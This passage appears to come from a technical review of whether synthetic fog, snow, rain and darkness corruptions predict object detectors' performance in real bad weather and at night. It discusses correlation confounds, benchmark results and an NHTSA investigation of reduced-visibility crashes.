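Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. Their results for single conditions are evidence against this. The networks' ranking in synthetic fog was a poor guide to their ranking in real fog. Synthetic frost, which the program creates by laying a photograph of ice crystals over the image, was a better guide. They also found that synthetic snow predicts real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker.

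A high correlation can also arise without any help from the synthetic weather. The 26 networks range from U-Net, a design from 2015, to much stronger ones from 2023, and a better network usually scores higher on every set of images. Suppose that the synthetic and the real scores each have a correlation of 0.85 with the scores on clear images and 0.76 with each other. Among networks with the same score on clear images, the correlation between synthetic and real scores is then only

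(0.76 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.14

The 0.85 is invented, but Mahin and Das's scores for five detectors suggest it isn't extreme. The correlation between a detector's mAP on clear BDD100K photographs and its average on ACDC is 0.99. Much of that is due to DETR, which scores far below the others on both datasets, but the correlation is still 0.90 for the other four. A synthetic test is only worth running to rank detectors if it predicts their scores in real adverse conditions better than clear photographs do. To find out, a study would have to report how well clear scores correlate with those real scores too, or compare how much each detector's score drops instead of the scores themselves.

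There is less evidence for object detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors and 76 segmentation models under synthetic corruptions, including depth-based fog and low light. It states that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real-world changes, but it used real photographs of bad conditions only for segmentation. The segmentation result may not hold for detectors, because large areas such as road and sky matter as much as cars in segmentation, and a network can label most of their pixels correctly in conditions where a detector misses every distant pedestrian. The synthetic rain of Tijink and colleagues, described in the previous section, likewise clearly improved segmentation but did not consistently improve detection.

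*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow using labelled photographs of real weather. It measures two image statistics for each condition, and every severity level has to fall within the middle 80% of the values found in the real photographs. This gives the levels a better basis than arbitrary numbers, but *CrowdCC* cautions that the check covers only appearance, not whether rankings carry over to real weather.

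### Which condition turns out to be the weakest

A correlation calculated across networks for one condition can't show whether a detector is weaker in snow or at night. That takes synthetic and real results for several conditions on the same detector. No such set is at hand for a detector in these studies, but Pettersen and Zhu and Mahin and Das tested two similar pairs. The table shows the average severity at first failure on synthetic images, where a low value means a weak detector, beside the loss of mAP@50 on ACDC:

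| Condition | Faster R-CNN, synthetic | Faster R-CNN, real | YOLO11, synthetic | YOLO11, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.365 | 16% | 0.151 | 24% |
| Rain | 0.621 | 19% | 0.402 | 24% |
| Fog | 0.700 | none | 0.611 | none |
| Darkness | 0.988 | 50% | 0.905 | 54% |

Darkness is the least harmful of the four conditions in the synthetic test but by far the most harmful in real photographs. The exact order of snow, rain and fog means little, because the two studies used different training data, measures and sizes of YOLO11, and because an operator's severity scale is arbitrary. Those differences probably do not explain the whole reversal for darkness.

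Night was also hard for detectors in tests on other real photographs. In the test by Michaelis and colleagues, Faster R-CNN lost 28% of its daytime score at night, compared with 15% in snow. The cone detector that Teeti, Muşat and colleagues tested on a racing car did much worse after sunset than with drops on the lens. The synthetic result was misleading probably because the darkness operator leaves out the noise, blur and uneven lighting of a real night. An operator that adds these might rank the conditions correctly, and ACDC's night photographs would be a good check.

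Pettersen and Zhu themselves describe the transfer from generated to real weather as a persistent challenge, and mention doubts about whether digital rain, fog and snow reproduce what happens in a sensor. Their results can still help in choosing what to examine next, but they are not a safe basis for removing a condition from the list, especially darkness.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It later counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and in March 2026 upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of its investigations, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA suspects that the system fails to detect when its view has deteriorated and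 to warn the driver, but an open investigation is not a finding that a defect exists. Even a complete record of these crashes could not isolate the object detector's performance, because a car can crash after a correct detection if the planning software or the driver reacts too late, and a missed pedestrian causes no crash if the driver brakes in time. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance that all the cars drove in similar conditions.
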